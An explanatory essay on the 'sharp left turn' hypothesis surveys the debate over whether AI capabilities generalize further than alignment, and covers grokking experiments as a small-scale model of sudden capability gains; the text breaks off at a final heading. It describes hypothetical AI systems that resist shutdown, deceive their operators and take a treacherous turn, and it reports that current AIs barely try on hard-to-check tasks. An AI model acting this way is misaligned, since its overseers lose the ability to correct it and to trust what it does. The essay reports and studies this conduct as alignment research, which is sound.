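# Reproducing the Sharp Left Turn in Experiments: Sudden Capability Gains and the Failure of Alignment

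## What the sharp left turn claims

The sharp left turn is a hypothesis about how an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system could become dangerous. According to the hypothesis, the system's abilities will at some point, perhaps quite suddenly, start to work far outside the situations its developers trained it in, but the training that made it safe will not carry over. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, set out the hypothesis in a 2022 post titled *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares was writing about systems much more powerful than any that then existed, and supported the hypothesis mainly by analogy and argument. But parts of it concern things that researchers can observe in current models.

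### How developers make a language model

Most of the relevant experiments use language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the network computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It generates text by picking one, adding it to the end and repeating the process. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce some measure of error. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) divides this training into three stages.

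In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from an enormous general collection and picks up most of its knowledge and general ability. The result is a base model, which is fluent but not yet adapted to any particular job. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want, such as following an instruction. According to Amo Alonso and Pavone, this stage teaches little new ability and mostly shapes how the model responds. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

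The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two kinds of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, and developers use it largely to make a model helpful and safe. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. It mainly raises a model's ability, and its rewards need not contain any signal about safety. The training stages overlap in practice, so a developer may well keep increasing a model's ability after aligning it.

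### Capability, alignment and distribution shift

A capability is what a system can do when it tries, and researchers measure it by performance on tasks. An alignment property is a tendency that developers wanted and trained for, such as honesty, accepting shutdown or declining harmful requests. A lack of capability can easily look like an alignment property. If a model can explain how to pick locks but declines to instruct a burglar, it has been well trained in this respect. A weaker model that can't explain lock-picking will also fail to instruct the burglar, so a crude test would give both models the same score.

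Capabilities and alignment properties can both break down in situations unlike those a system was trained on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines distribution shift as a difference between the probability distributions of the training and test data, or p_train ≠ p_test. It describes several kinds, including covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same. In label shift, the right responses become more or less common, and in concept shift, the right response to a given input changes. A capability or alignment property generalizes if it persists under such a shift.

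The shift in Soares's hypothesis looks most like covariate shift, because the developers want the same things as before but the system now acts in situations where nobody has shown it what they want. Part of the shift comes from the system's own increase in capability. For example, a program that becomes able to edit its configuration files faces a new choice about whether to disable its off switch, even if nobody has changed anything around it.

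### The hypothesis and the OpenMind story

Soares expects some team to eventually build a system that generalizes well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. The system probably wouldn't need specific training for its most impressive feats, much as humans reached the moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares predicts that, in the same step, the system's alignment properties will prove shallow and fail to generalize.

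A fictional developer called OpenMind illustrates the prediction. OpenMind trains its systems in video games and other simulated environments, and finds it easy to make them pursue an objective described in English. It trains a system to let "operator-designated" characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for leaving the world mostly undisturbed. The system also learns to answer moral dilemmas as well as any other kind of question, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy.

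Then the system takes the sharp left turn, and its capabilities improve quickly outside the training environments. OpenMind's staff had trained it out of a habit of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that correction generalizes without trouble, but its training to accept shutdown does not. The system begins to avoid being shut down and deceives its operators when that is useful. Soares's explanation is that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate and effective thinking from many different tasks, while nothing comparable leads it to adopt its developers' objectives. Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities.

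In a sharp left turn, developers could lose both the ability to direct a system towards a chosen objective and the separate ability to keep it corrigible, which means cautious, low in impact and willing to be shut down. Soares illustrates these abilities with a task from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry that exactly requires great capability. If the AI does so rather than something else, its developers can direct it, and the fact that it then stops suggests that it is corrigible. After the turn, OpenMind's system could perhaps make the copy, but its developers could no longer rely on it to pursue that task or to stop afterwards.

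In a follow-up post, Soares separated two effects that the OpenMind story combines. Alignment generalizes less well than capability, and the turn also breaks alignment properties that the system already had. Suppose OpenMind's system still leaves a video game when told to, but resists removal from a power company's network. Then its training has failed to generalize. If it also resists removal from the video game, where it used to comply, the turn has broken its earlier compliance. An experimenter who tested only the new situations could not distinguish these outcomes.

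Readers disagree somewhat about how specific the hypothesis is. A review of the 2022 post, *Sharp Left Turn*, objects that many readers took it for the simple observation that capabilities generalize more than alignment, and missed the dynamics that are supposed to make alignment fail. On the reviewer's account, a network in reinforcement learning may start as a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goal. Training favours a more coherent agent because it scores better, but nothing in the training requires that agent to inherit the goal of the collection it replaces. The account is an intuition, not a derivation, and the reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem. But if it is right, finding only that a model's alignment lags behind its capability would be weak evidence for a sharp left turn.

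### Why good results beforehand settle little

OpenMind's alignment results were good before the turn, and Soares expects the same of real AI systems. He predicts in a footnote to the post that they will get better at various alignment measures before any turn, and that this will create a false sense of security.

Some current assessments fit that description. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a text first written for colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Similarly, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. This trend does little to decide between Soares's hypothesis and the view that alignment simply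 improves along with capability, because people who hold either view would have expected it.

Soares anticipates the complaint that this makes the hypothesis unfalsifiable, and says the prediction could change with either a better technical understanding of intelligence or evidence of systems passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. But Soares cannot say in advance which thresholds these are. This weakness makes the hypothesis hard to test by watching ordinary progress, and is a good reason to try producing the transition deliberately in a system small enough to be harmless.

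### The hypothesis as separate claims

Testing the hypothesis is easier once it is in pieces. Victoria Krakovna, who posts as Vika, and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind supplied the pieces in August 2022. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, list three main claims and two optional ones:

- Claim 1: Capabilities generalize far. A single system performs well in many new domains, which nobody optimized it for, without any tuning specific to those domains.
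- Claim 1a (optional): Capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time.
- Claim 1b (optional): Capabilities generalize in a discrete phase transition, and not continuously.
- Claim 2: Alignment techniques that worked previously fail during this transition.
- Claim 3: Humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system during it.

The optional claims increase the risk, but the hypothesis does not require them. Even claim 1b, which makes the turn sharp, is optional. A system would still satisfy claims 1 and 2 if its capabilities spread gradually over a year while its alignment training stopped working.

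Krakovna and colleagues suggest that claim 1b could come true through a capability overhang, in which many of a system's skills improve steadily but one missing skill limits how well it can use them. Once the system gains that skill, its performance rises in many domains at once, which would also satisfy claim 1a. Their examples include situational awareness, which is a system's understanding of its place in the world and of how its training and deployment work. OpenMind's system might know a lot about computers and people for a long time but be unable to plan with that knowledge until it understands what it is and who operates it.

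Claim 2 is a strong claim because it requires a qualitative break, in which the new capability comes from a new source and the old techniques no longer apply. For example, if pretraining had already put an ability in place and the right prompt brought it out, a technique that works by adjusting weights during training would come too late. One of the four researchers later observed that the more widely shared account of AI risk needs claims 1 and 3 but only a weaker form of claim 2, in which alignment techniques fall short in some way. Evidence against the sharp left turn would therefore leave much of the broader worry in place.

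Researchers can test claims 1, 1a, 1b and 2 in a laboratory, at least on small systems, by measuring a model on many tasks at close intervals during training and checking whether earlier alignment training still has its effect after the model improves. Claim 3 mostly concerns society. Humans may fail to notice the transition because it is too fast or they are not paying attention, or they may notice it and still not fix the problem in time. Researchers could measure how quickly a monitoring tool detects a change in a model, but they can't learn from a training run whether a company would then withdraw a profitable product or whether its competitors would do the same.

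### The treacherous turn and recursive self-improvement

The sharp left turn differs from the treacherous turn, an older idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world according to its own values. In the standard version, the AI had those values all along and cooperated as a strategy. OpenMind's system, by contrast, need not have hidden anything. A perfect lie detector might therefore expose a system preparing a treacherous turn but find no deception before a sharp left turn.

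The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn with no concealment beforehand. In his example, an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and pleasant, and its behaviour improves as it becomes more capable. Eventually it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. This is close to a sharp left turn, since greater capability exposes a fault that good behaviour had masked. If there is a difference, it is that Bostrom's AI has a definite goal from the start and finds a new way to achieve it, while Soares's hypothesis also covers trained tendencies that never amounted to a goal. Behaviour alone may not distinguish these cases, since in all of them the system behaves well when weak and badly when strong.

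In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its own design, and the improved system then makes further improvements. According to a paraphrase by Mowshowitz (2026) in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects this within a few years. Soares calls it one way to take a sharp left turn, but not a necessary one. Humans far outstrip other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to redesign them. An experiment can therefore study the turn in a model that never modifies itself.

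### What there is to reproduce

Researchers use the term "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice of biology, for a model that they build or train to show a particular failure. In the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger said that current models are capable enough for researchers to build the feared system and study it directly. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues, 2023), the original proposal, recommends demonstrating each component of a failure in isolation before combining them. Researchers would first use explicit prompts or training to help produce the failure, then reduce that help step by step.

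What an experimental failure can prove depends on how much researchers did to cause it. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes constructed organisms, in which researchers directly train for the property they want to study, from natural ones, in which they alter a realistic training process and observe the result. The third type, the worst-case organism, is for stress-testing safety techniques. A constructed sharp left turn would show that one is possible. Soares makes the stronger claim that it happens by default, which only an organism closer to the natural type could support.

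In either case, a small-scale sharp left turn has three parts. The first is a capability jump, meaning a gain in capability that is large relative to the interval between measurements. The second is an alignment property that training produced and researchers measured before the jump. The third is that this property fails because of the jump. Failing after the jump is not enough, since a later round of training could have overwritten the OpenMind system's willingness to shut down even if there had been no jump. The questions are whether any experiment can produce all three parts in one system, and how many of the three experiments have produced so far.

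## Why capabilities might generalize further than alignment, and why they might not

In the OpenMind story, a system's habits of accurate thinking survive the sharp left turn, but its willingness to shut down does not. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised edition of a 2022 list of difficulties, Yudkowsky traces this asymmetry to a difference in feedback. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, so "reality hits back" when the errors show up in training, which then corrects the belief. Bad plans get much the same feedback. But a goal can match the training signal in every situation the developers tested and still be wrong elsewhere, and nothing in the world corrects it.

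A standard model of a decision-maker shows where the difference lies. The agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the agent's estimate of how likely each outcome is after the action, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. Experience can show that P is wrong. It can't show that U is wrong, because U only describes what the agent wants. Suppose two agents share the same P, and their versions of U agree about every outcome that occurs in training. They will behave identically there, earn the same score and part ways later. Neural networks do not come with separate components for P and U, so the formula illustrates the argument without proving it.

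*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, gives two examples. Suppose a quirk in the training data teaches a model that answers to logarithm problems almost always start with the digit 2. Later the model miscalculates a logarithm while simulating a suspension bridge, gets absurd results, and tracks down the error without its developers' help. Now suppose that training meant to make the model nice also rewarded flattery, so that it came to value making people dependent on it. The model might notice this desire, but it would judge it by its other current desires, and no failed calculation would reveal a mistake. A model that wanted to have whatever values its developers intended would be an exception, but the developers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's other desires.

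Soares describes general capability as an attractor well, a region that training moves into from many starting points. Chess, programming and bridge design all reward accurate prediction and sensible planning, so training on any of them pushes in roughly the same direction. The well does not determine what the system uses these skills for, and Soares sees no comparable well that would draw the system's goals towards the ones its developers prefer.

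The Goodfire essay adds that such a well lets capability training succeed despite mistakes. Developers who meant to train a model on weather records but accidentally used Spanish Wikipedia would still get a more knowledgeable model. Alignment training needs much more precision. If human raters reward agreeableness slightly more than sincerity, a sincere model will not score best.

So far the argument explains only why alignment would fail to generalize to new situations. Soares needs a further premise to conclude that the jump also breaks existing alignment, which is that capable systems have instrumental reasons to drop the constraints their developers trained into them. A robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, and the same is true of nearly any other goal. Yudkowsky compares training a general reasoner to accept shutdown with teaching a system that has grasped arithmetic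 that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might produce that answer on familiar problems, but it would probably fail on new ones, where everything else the system knows implies 444. MIRI also looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that would accept shutdown without trying to cause it, and did not find one.

This premise depends on more conditions than the rest of the argument. A system has a reason to resist shutdown only if it pursues a goal that shutdown would frustrate and can work out that it would. MIRI's failure concerned idealized agents, and it is unclear how far it applies to networks that learn to accept shutdown from examples.

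### The analogy with human evolution

Soares and Yudkowsky support the argument with what they regard as the only known case of an optimization process producing general intelligence. Natural selection shaped our ancestors strictly around one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes through its own offspring or its relatives. But it did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire, since they could not have understood the concept of fitness.

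Humans can now understand genetic fitness, but they have not adopted it as their goal. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation of reproductive benefit. Meanwhile, their abilities took them to the moon. As evidence that this change in ability was sharp, Soares notes that humans far outperform other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

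The Goodfire essay describes the asymmetry between skills and goals within a single person. Adrenaline helps when facing a tiger but hurts in a math test, so people learn to calm themselves because they want to pass. They don't make a similar effort to realign their sexual desires with reproduction.

Yudkowsky also draws a lesson from when the break with fitness came. He places it late in humanity's 50,000-year rise, when a burst of technology overturned many of the conditions of ancestral life at about the same time. It had still not come when farming began, some 40,000 years in. If AI followed that pattern, an experiment that stopped soon after a model became general would end before the model's alignment failed.

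*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes's review of the debate, summarizes a reply by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who dispute that human alignment failed because humans are far from extinct and most of them still want children. Byrnes thinks natural selection is a poor stand-in for AI developers and replaces it with Ev, a fictional demigod who designs human brains and drives 100,000 years ago to promote genetic fitness. The design works well in tests in Africa, and Ev leaves. Ev returns today to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Whether Ev would be pleased depends on how one fills in the details of Ev's aims, but Ev would certainly be surprised. Developers who choose a system's training carefully could be surprised in the same way, because they too would be testing it in a world that the system later changes.

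### Whether culture explains the human jump

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, accepts that humans took a sharp left turn but denies that we can learn anything about AI from it. He attributes the turn to culture, which let humans pass on part of what they learned. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes pass to the next generation. Pope's rough calculation assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution does.

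AI developers do not waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run that already uses humanity's accumulated writing. Pope thinks there is no comparable store of unused learning for an AI system to draw on.

Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), and Pope answered at length in the comments. Pope's answer turns on a ratio of probabilities:

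P(human jump | general causes) / P(human jump | no general causes).

"General causes" means features of optimization that would produce a sharp left turn in AI as well as in evolution. The human jump is strong evidence for such causes if this ratio is much larger than 1. Pope thinks Soares assumes that the denominator is close to zero. But if cultural transmission made the jump nearly certain by itself, the denominator and the ratio are both close to 1, so the jump is no evidence either way.

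Mowshowitz countered by imagining a different history, in which civilization developed gradually over millions of years and humans consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness all along. He argued that this history would have been reassuring about AI, so the actual one should be at least somewhat worrying. Pope replied that such a world is close to impossible. Mowshowitz conceded that if the human jump really was overdetermined, people should stop citing it and discuss the underlying mechanisms, but he did not accept that it was so clearly overdetermined.

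Pope's account of history is also open to doubt. Other animals pass on learned behaviour too, as when the young imitate their parents, so this ability may not be enough to explain why only humans advanced so quickly. Mowshowitz also thinks AI could repeat the process Pope describes, since AIs that do AI research or gather their own training data would resemble people working out how to teach others. Pope agrees that either could bring fast progress, but he expects a smaller jump than culture produced and expects alignment mostly to survive it.

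Pope bases that expectation partly on experience. He lists eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent capability advances, such as better rules for dividing computing power between model size and training data. He expects some interference but no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. He proposes testing this by pairing one of each and measuring whether the capability advance makes the alignment technique less effective. Mowshowitz objects that the techniques have worked on systems of broadly similar ability, while the hypothesis predicts that they will fail on much more capable ones. Pope's test would measure the relevant effect, but a reassuring result would be much stronger evidence if the capability gain were large.

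### How a jump could happen

Even if evolution is uninformative, several mechanisms could produce a capability jump in an AI system. One is learning outside gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights. A system might write documents for its own later use, or search for prompts that make it work better, and so improve faster than it does through training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested other possibilities, such as reasoning about how to think better or handing work to subordinate agents. Such learning is a particular problem for alignment techniques that act through gradient descent, because they no longer affect the process that produces the new abilities.

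Alternatively, gradient descent might itself produce a general learning method. Early in training, a network may rely on separate rules of thumb for chess, arithmetic and conversation. If training then produces a single procedure for learning any of these subjects, that procedure could replace the separate rules and learn new subjects much faster. The replaced rules might include a learned tendency to avoid causing damage in Minecraft.

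More memory or thinking time could have a similar effect without any change to the weights. A system with lasting memory might pass a critical point as its knowledge grows. Restricting the memory may not prevent this, since the system's outputs change the world and some of the information in them returns in later inputs. A good explanation of how to reason step by step might also let a system do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it previously needed for a day's worth.

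The last mechanism is the capability overhang, in which one missing skill holds back many others. That skill might be situational awareness, or it might be a better method of learning from low-quality data, which would make everything the system had already read more useful.

Current reasoning models do better when they generate more intermediate text, so extra thinking time adds ability. It is still uncertain whether the gain ever comes as a jump and whether alignment keeps up with it. The mechanisms by themselves would explain a jump, but not what happens to alignment.

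### The case that alignment generalizes further

Reinforcement learning from human feedback often involves training two networks, a reward model that scores answers and a policy that writes them. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, starts from a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on this method, that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. Millidge thinks this is true quite broadly, because it is easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about.

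He gives several reasons. Reward models need few resources and are often just a small layer on top of a much larger model. Language models also learn a good deal about human values from ordinary text, and can tell ethical from unethical situations about as well as people can. A system that only judges can handle uncertainty by assuming that anything unfamiliar is bad, but a system that acts must explore in the right way. In mathematics, checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Young children know well what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it.

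If this is right, human preferences can guide a system well beyond what humans know how to do. Byrnes says, for example, that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one.

The ease of training reward models is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small layer can judge well largely by using what the big model beneath it has already learned. Direct comparisons of judges don't settle much either. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) studied direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. Such a policy contains an implicit judge, because one can calculate from its probabilities which of two answers it favours. On five datasets that differed from the training data, this implicit judge was less accurate than a separate reward model by 3% on average and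 by 7% at most. Both are judges, so the result cannot show that judging generalizes further than acting. If anything, it is slightly discouraging, since a deployed system's alignment depends on what the policy has learned.

A more basic difficulty is that a system can know what people want without wanting it. Soares expects capable systems to answer moral questions well, and OpenMind's system could presumably still have reported, after its turn, that its operators wanted it to shut down. Millidge gives good reasons to think that an accurate way of judging outcomes will be available, but the system also has to act on those judgments. He admits that he does not fully understand how to instil values in the parts of an agent that act without planning. He also warns that a policy trained hard against a reward model may find cases that the reward model scores wrongly, particularly if the policy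 is much more powerful than the reward model.

### Supervised and autonomous systems

Byrnes thinks each side is describing a different kind of system. His explanation rests on three ingredients of progress: generating ideas, selecting the better ones, and accumulating the results so new ideas can build on them. Natural selection and science both have all three. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody has given them new information.

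When models are trained on model-generated outputs, selecting the good ones is often the hard part. In Pope's description, a model produces many outputs, a classifier picks the best, and a new model trains on those. Developers can repeat the cycle as long as the classifier's scores reflect real quality. In chess they always do, because the rules determine who won, but in most fields high scores eventually stop indicating good work. Byrnes adds that people have discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together, which improves with practice and works even in fields without an outside check.

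A system that ran this loop on its own would keep discovering new options and new ways of thinking, and each discovery would take it further from its training. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. The same methods of inquiry work in any orderly domain, as the scientific method has worked for both physics and biotechnology, so the system's capabilities would generalize across this shift, but there would be no similar reason for its alignment to generalize.

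Much therefore depends on whether people take part in the loop. If an AI makes suggestions while people select and build on them, people can judge each new option as it appears. Millidge's argument fits this arrangement well, because human judgements keep up with the discoveries. Soares's argument fits a system that goes round the loop many times before anyone looks. Hubinger judged in 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, which puts the models of that time nearer to the case where people take part.

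Byrnes does not expect this to last. An AI that runs a company has to keep figuring out new things, and nobody can approve each of them in advance. He expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and is mostly pessimistic about the result. He is less sure about an AI that uses the loop only to solve technical problems people have set, and considers it neither safe by default nor doomed.

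If his account is right, experiments should show that alignment depends on how long a system has worked unsupervised as well as on how capable it is. Two copies of one model could start with the same scores and end up with different alignment if people reviewed only one of them along the way.

When Byrnes wrote the review in early 2025, he said that publicly available AI models did not have the full loop to any significant degree, and that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing conjecture. Results in mathematics have since made the second claim and much of the first out of date. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge in which entrants had a week to get AI models to solve ten research-level questions. AI at least partly solved as many as eight. In August, Willison (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model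 had solved ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. OpenAI published formal versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, but did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

An AI can't find proofs like these without generating many ideas and dropping the bad ones. A proof checker can confirm a finished proof, but it can't be used to judge which half-formed ideas are worth pursuing. In mathematics, then, AI now has the first two ingredients, including some of the discernment that Byrnes thought so important. It is less clear how far this extends to fields without reliable checks. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* finds that AIs barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual work and writing.

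The part of his remark about accumulation has held up best. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, language models lack continual learning, so telling a model in conversation that it did a good job does not change its weights. In the discussion of a later post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argued that written notes cannot make up for this. He imagined an experiment, which nobody had run, in which a model is trained on data without any linear algebra and then given linear algebra textbooks. He predicted that the model could not go beyond the books, because its weights would stay fixed and it would read every page as a beginner. One critic replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, and that automating AI research may not require that many new concepts.

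Byrnes also said there that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames in mathematics. That judgement predates the strongest AI mathematics of 2026, so it may be out of date. In any case, developers can train the next model on what the last one discovered, so knowledge accumulates across models even if no single model learns continually. People remain part of this loop as long as they choose the training data.

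### What an experimenter would see

Different mechanisms for a capability jump would produce different experimental results. The table gives the most natural predictions, assuming Soares is right about alignment. If Millidge is right, the failures in the last column should be rare.

| Mechanism | Trace in capability | Where alignment would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learning outside gradient descent | Scores rise while the weights stay fixed, and fall again if the experimenter deletes the system's notes | Late in long runs, though a fresh copy still passes |
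| A general learning method replaces narrow rules | At one point in training, the model starts to learn many unrelated tasks from few examples | At the same point in training, possibly even in familiar situations |
| More memory or thinking time | Scores depend on the allowance, perhaps with a threshold | Above some allowance, with good behaviour returning when the experimenter reduces it |
| One missing skill | Separate skills improve smoothly, but tasks that combine them improve suddenly | In situations where the new skill gives the system new options |
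| Unsupervised generation, selection and accumulation | The system keeps improving without new data from people | Increasingly with time since the last human review |

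## Grokking as a small-scale model of a sudden capability gain

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early but only much later, often abruptly, begins to handle examples it has never seen. In the best-understood cases, one general procedure replaces a large store of memorized answers. This closely resembles one proposed mechanism for a sharp left turn, in which a general method replaces narrow rules, so grokking is a natural way to study a sudden capability gain in the laboratory.

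### The original finding

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described the effect in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each task was a table for an operation on two symbols, such as division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers 0 to 96, and counting past 96 returns to 0. The researchers trained a network on a random part of the table and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn the symbols' properties from the equations they appeared in.

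For division, the network trained on half of the table and answered those equations almost perfectly after fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalizing until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to reach the same accuracy. Anyone who stopped the run at 10,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorized the training equations and learned nothing about division.

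The length of the delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When the training set contained 25–30% of the table for a task about rearranging five objects, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, the delay mostly disappeared and the two accuracies rose together. For some operations, including x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table. Grokking therefore needs a fairly specific amount of data, just enough for a general solution.

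### How a network adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Given two numbers a and b, the network scores each of the 113 possible answers c, and its answer is the one with the highest score.

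The learned procedure treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock with 113 hours:

1. The network converts a into the wave values cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the wave's frequency.
2. It combines these values into waves of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
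3. For each candidate c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This is largest when c is the right answer.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds the results. The network in the main experiment used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which equals 37 modulo 113. For c = 37, a + b − c equals 113, so every wave completes a whole number of cycles and reaches its maximum value of 1. With a single wave, some wrong answers would score almost as high. At k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because it is eight steps from 37 and 8 × 14 = 112, almost exactly one full cycle. Adding the other four waves with equal weight separates the two answers, giving 37 a score of 5 and 45 a score of about 1.4.

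The network learned all of this on its own during training. Nanda and colleagues found it in the weights and checked their finding by deleting parts of the computation. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### Progress that accuracy does not show

Once the researchers knew the procedure, they could look for it in earlier versions of the same network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change fairly smoothly while the visible result is still flat. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five key frequencies are kept in its output, so it falls as the wave procedure improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training set when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on waves instead of memorized answers.

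| Epochs (passes through the training set) | Phase | Error on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Still high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. The circuit for adding with waves was in place well before the jump in accuracy, which came only in the cleanup phase, as the network lost its memorized answers. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the same work, attributes the delay to the remaining memorization. Even a partly memorizing network does extremely badly on unseen pairs, so the new circuit could not produce high accuracy on them until most of the old solution was gone.

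These measures could not have warned anyone during the first run, because calculating them requires the five frequencies, which the researchers got from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this as typical of progress measures. Even with the measures, Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come.

### Why the general solution wins

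The network already answered every training example correctly, so it is not obvious why training changed it any further. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer that training was minimizing two things at once:

total loss = prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights).

The second term is weight decay, which penalizes large weights with strength α. Even when the network answers correctly, some prediction error remains. The network can reduce it by becoming more confident, but this normally takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. When a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit both fit the training data, shifting weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one lowers the total loss.

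A memorizing circuit has to store something for nearly every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. The wave procedure handles new pairs without storing anything more, so it becomes the more efficient of the two once the training set exceeds some critical size.

For the delay to occur, the generalizing circuit must be not only more efficient but also slower to learn, so that the network memorizes first. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a toy model in which training adjusted the strengths of two fixed answer tables. The model grokked when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn than the memorizing one. When the general table was less efficient, the error on unseen examples never fell, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, it fell immediately. Why generalizing circuits are slower to learn in real networks is unsettled.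 One speculation, from the earlier write-up, is that the parts of such a circuit are of little use until all of them are roughly in place, so training strengthens each one only weakly at first.

Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict two effects that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported. The first is ungrokking. If a network has already generalized and training continues on a subset of the data smaller than the critical size, memorization becomes the more efficient solution and the network should return to it. In their experiments, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from near-perfect to near zero when the subset was below a sharp threshold in size, and the strength of weight decay did not affect this threshold. The researchers only removed training examples, so new examples could not have overwritten the old skill.

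The other effect is semi-grokking, a late improvement that stops partway. Near the critical size the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a mixture might survive. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended this way, one of them at 83% accuracy. This supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed for semi-grokking but did not require it. The researchers also guess that many of these runs would have generalized fully with more training.

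### What sets the timing

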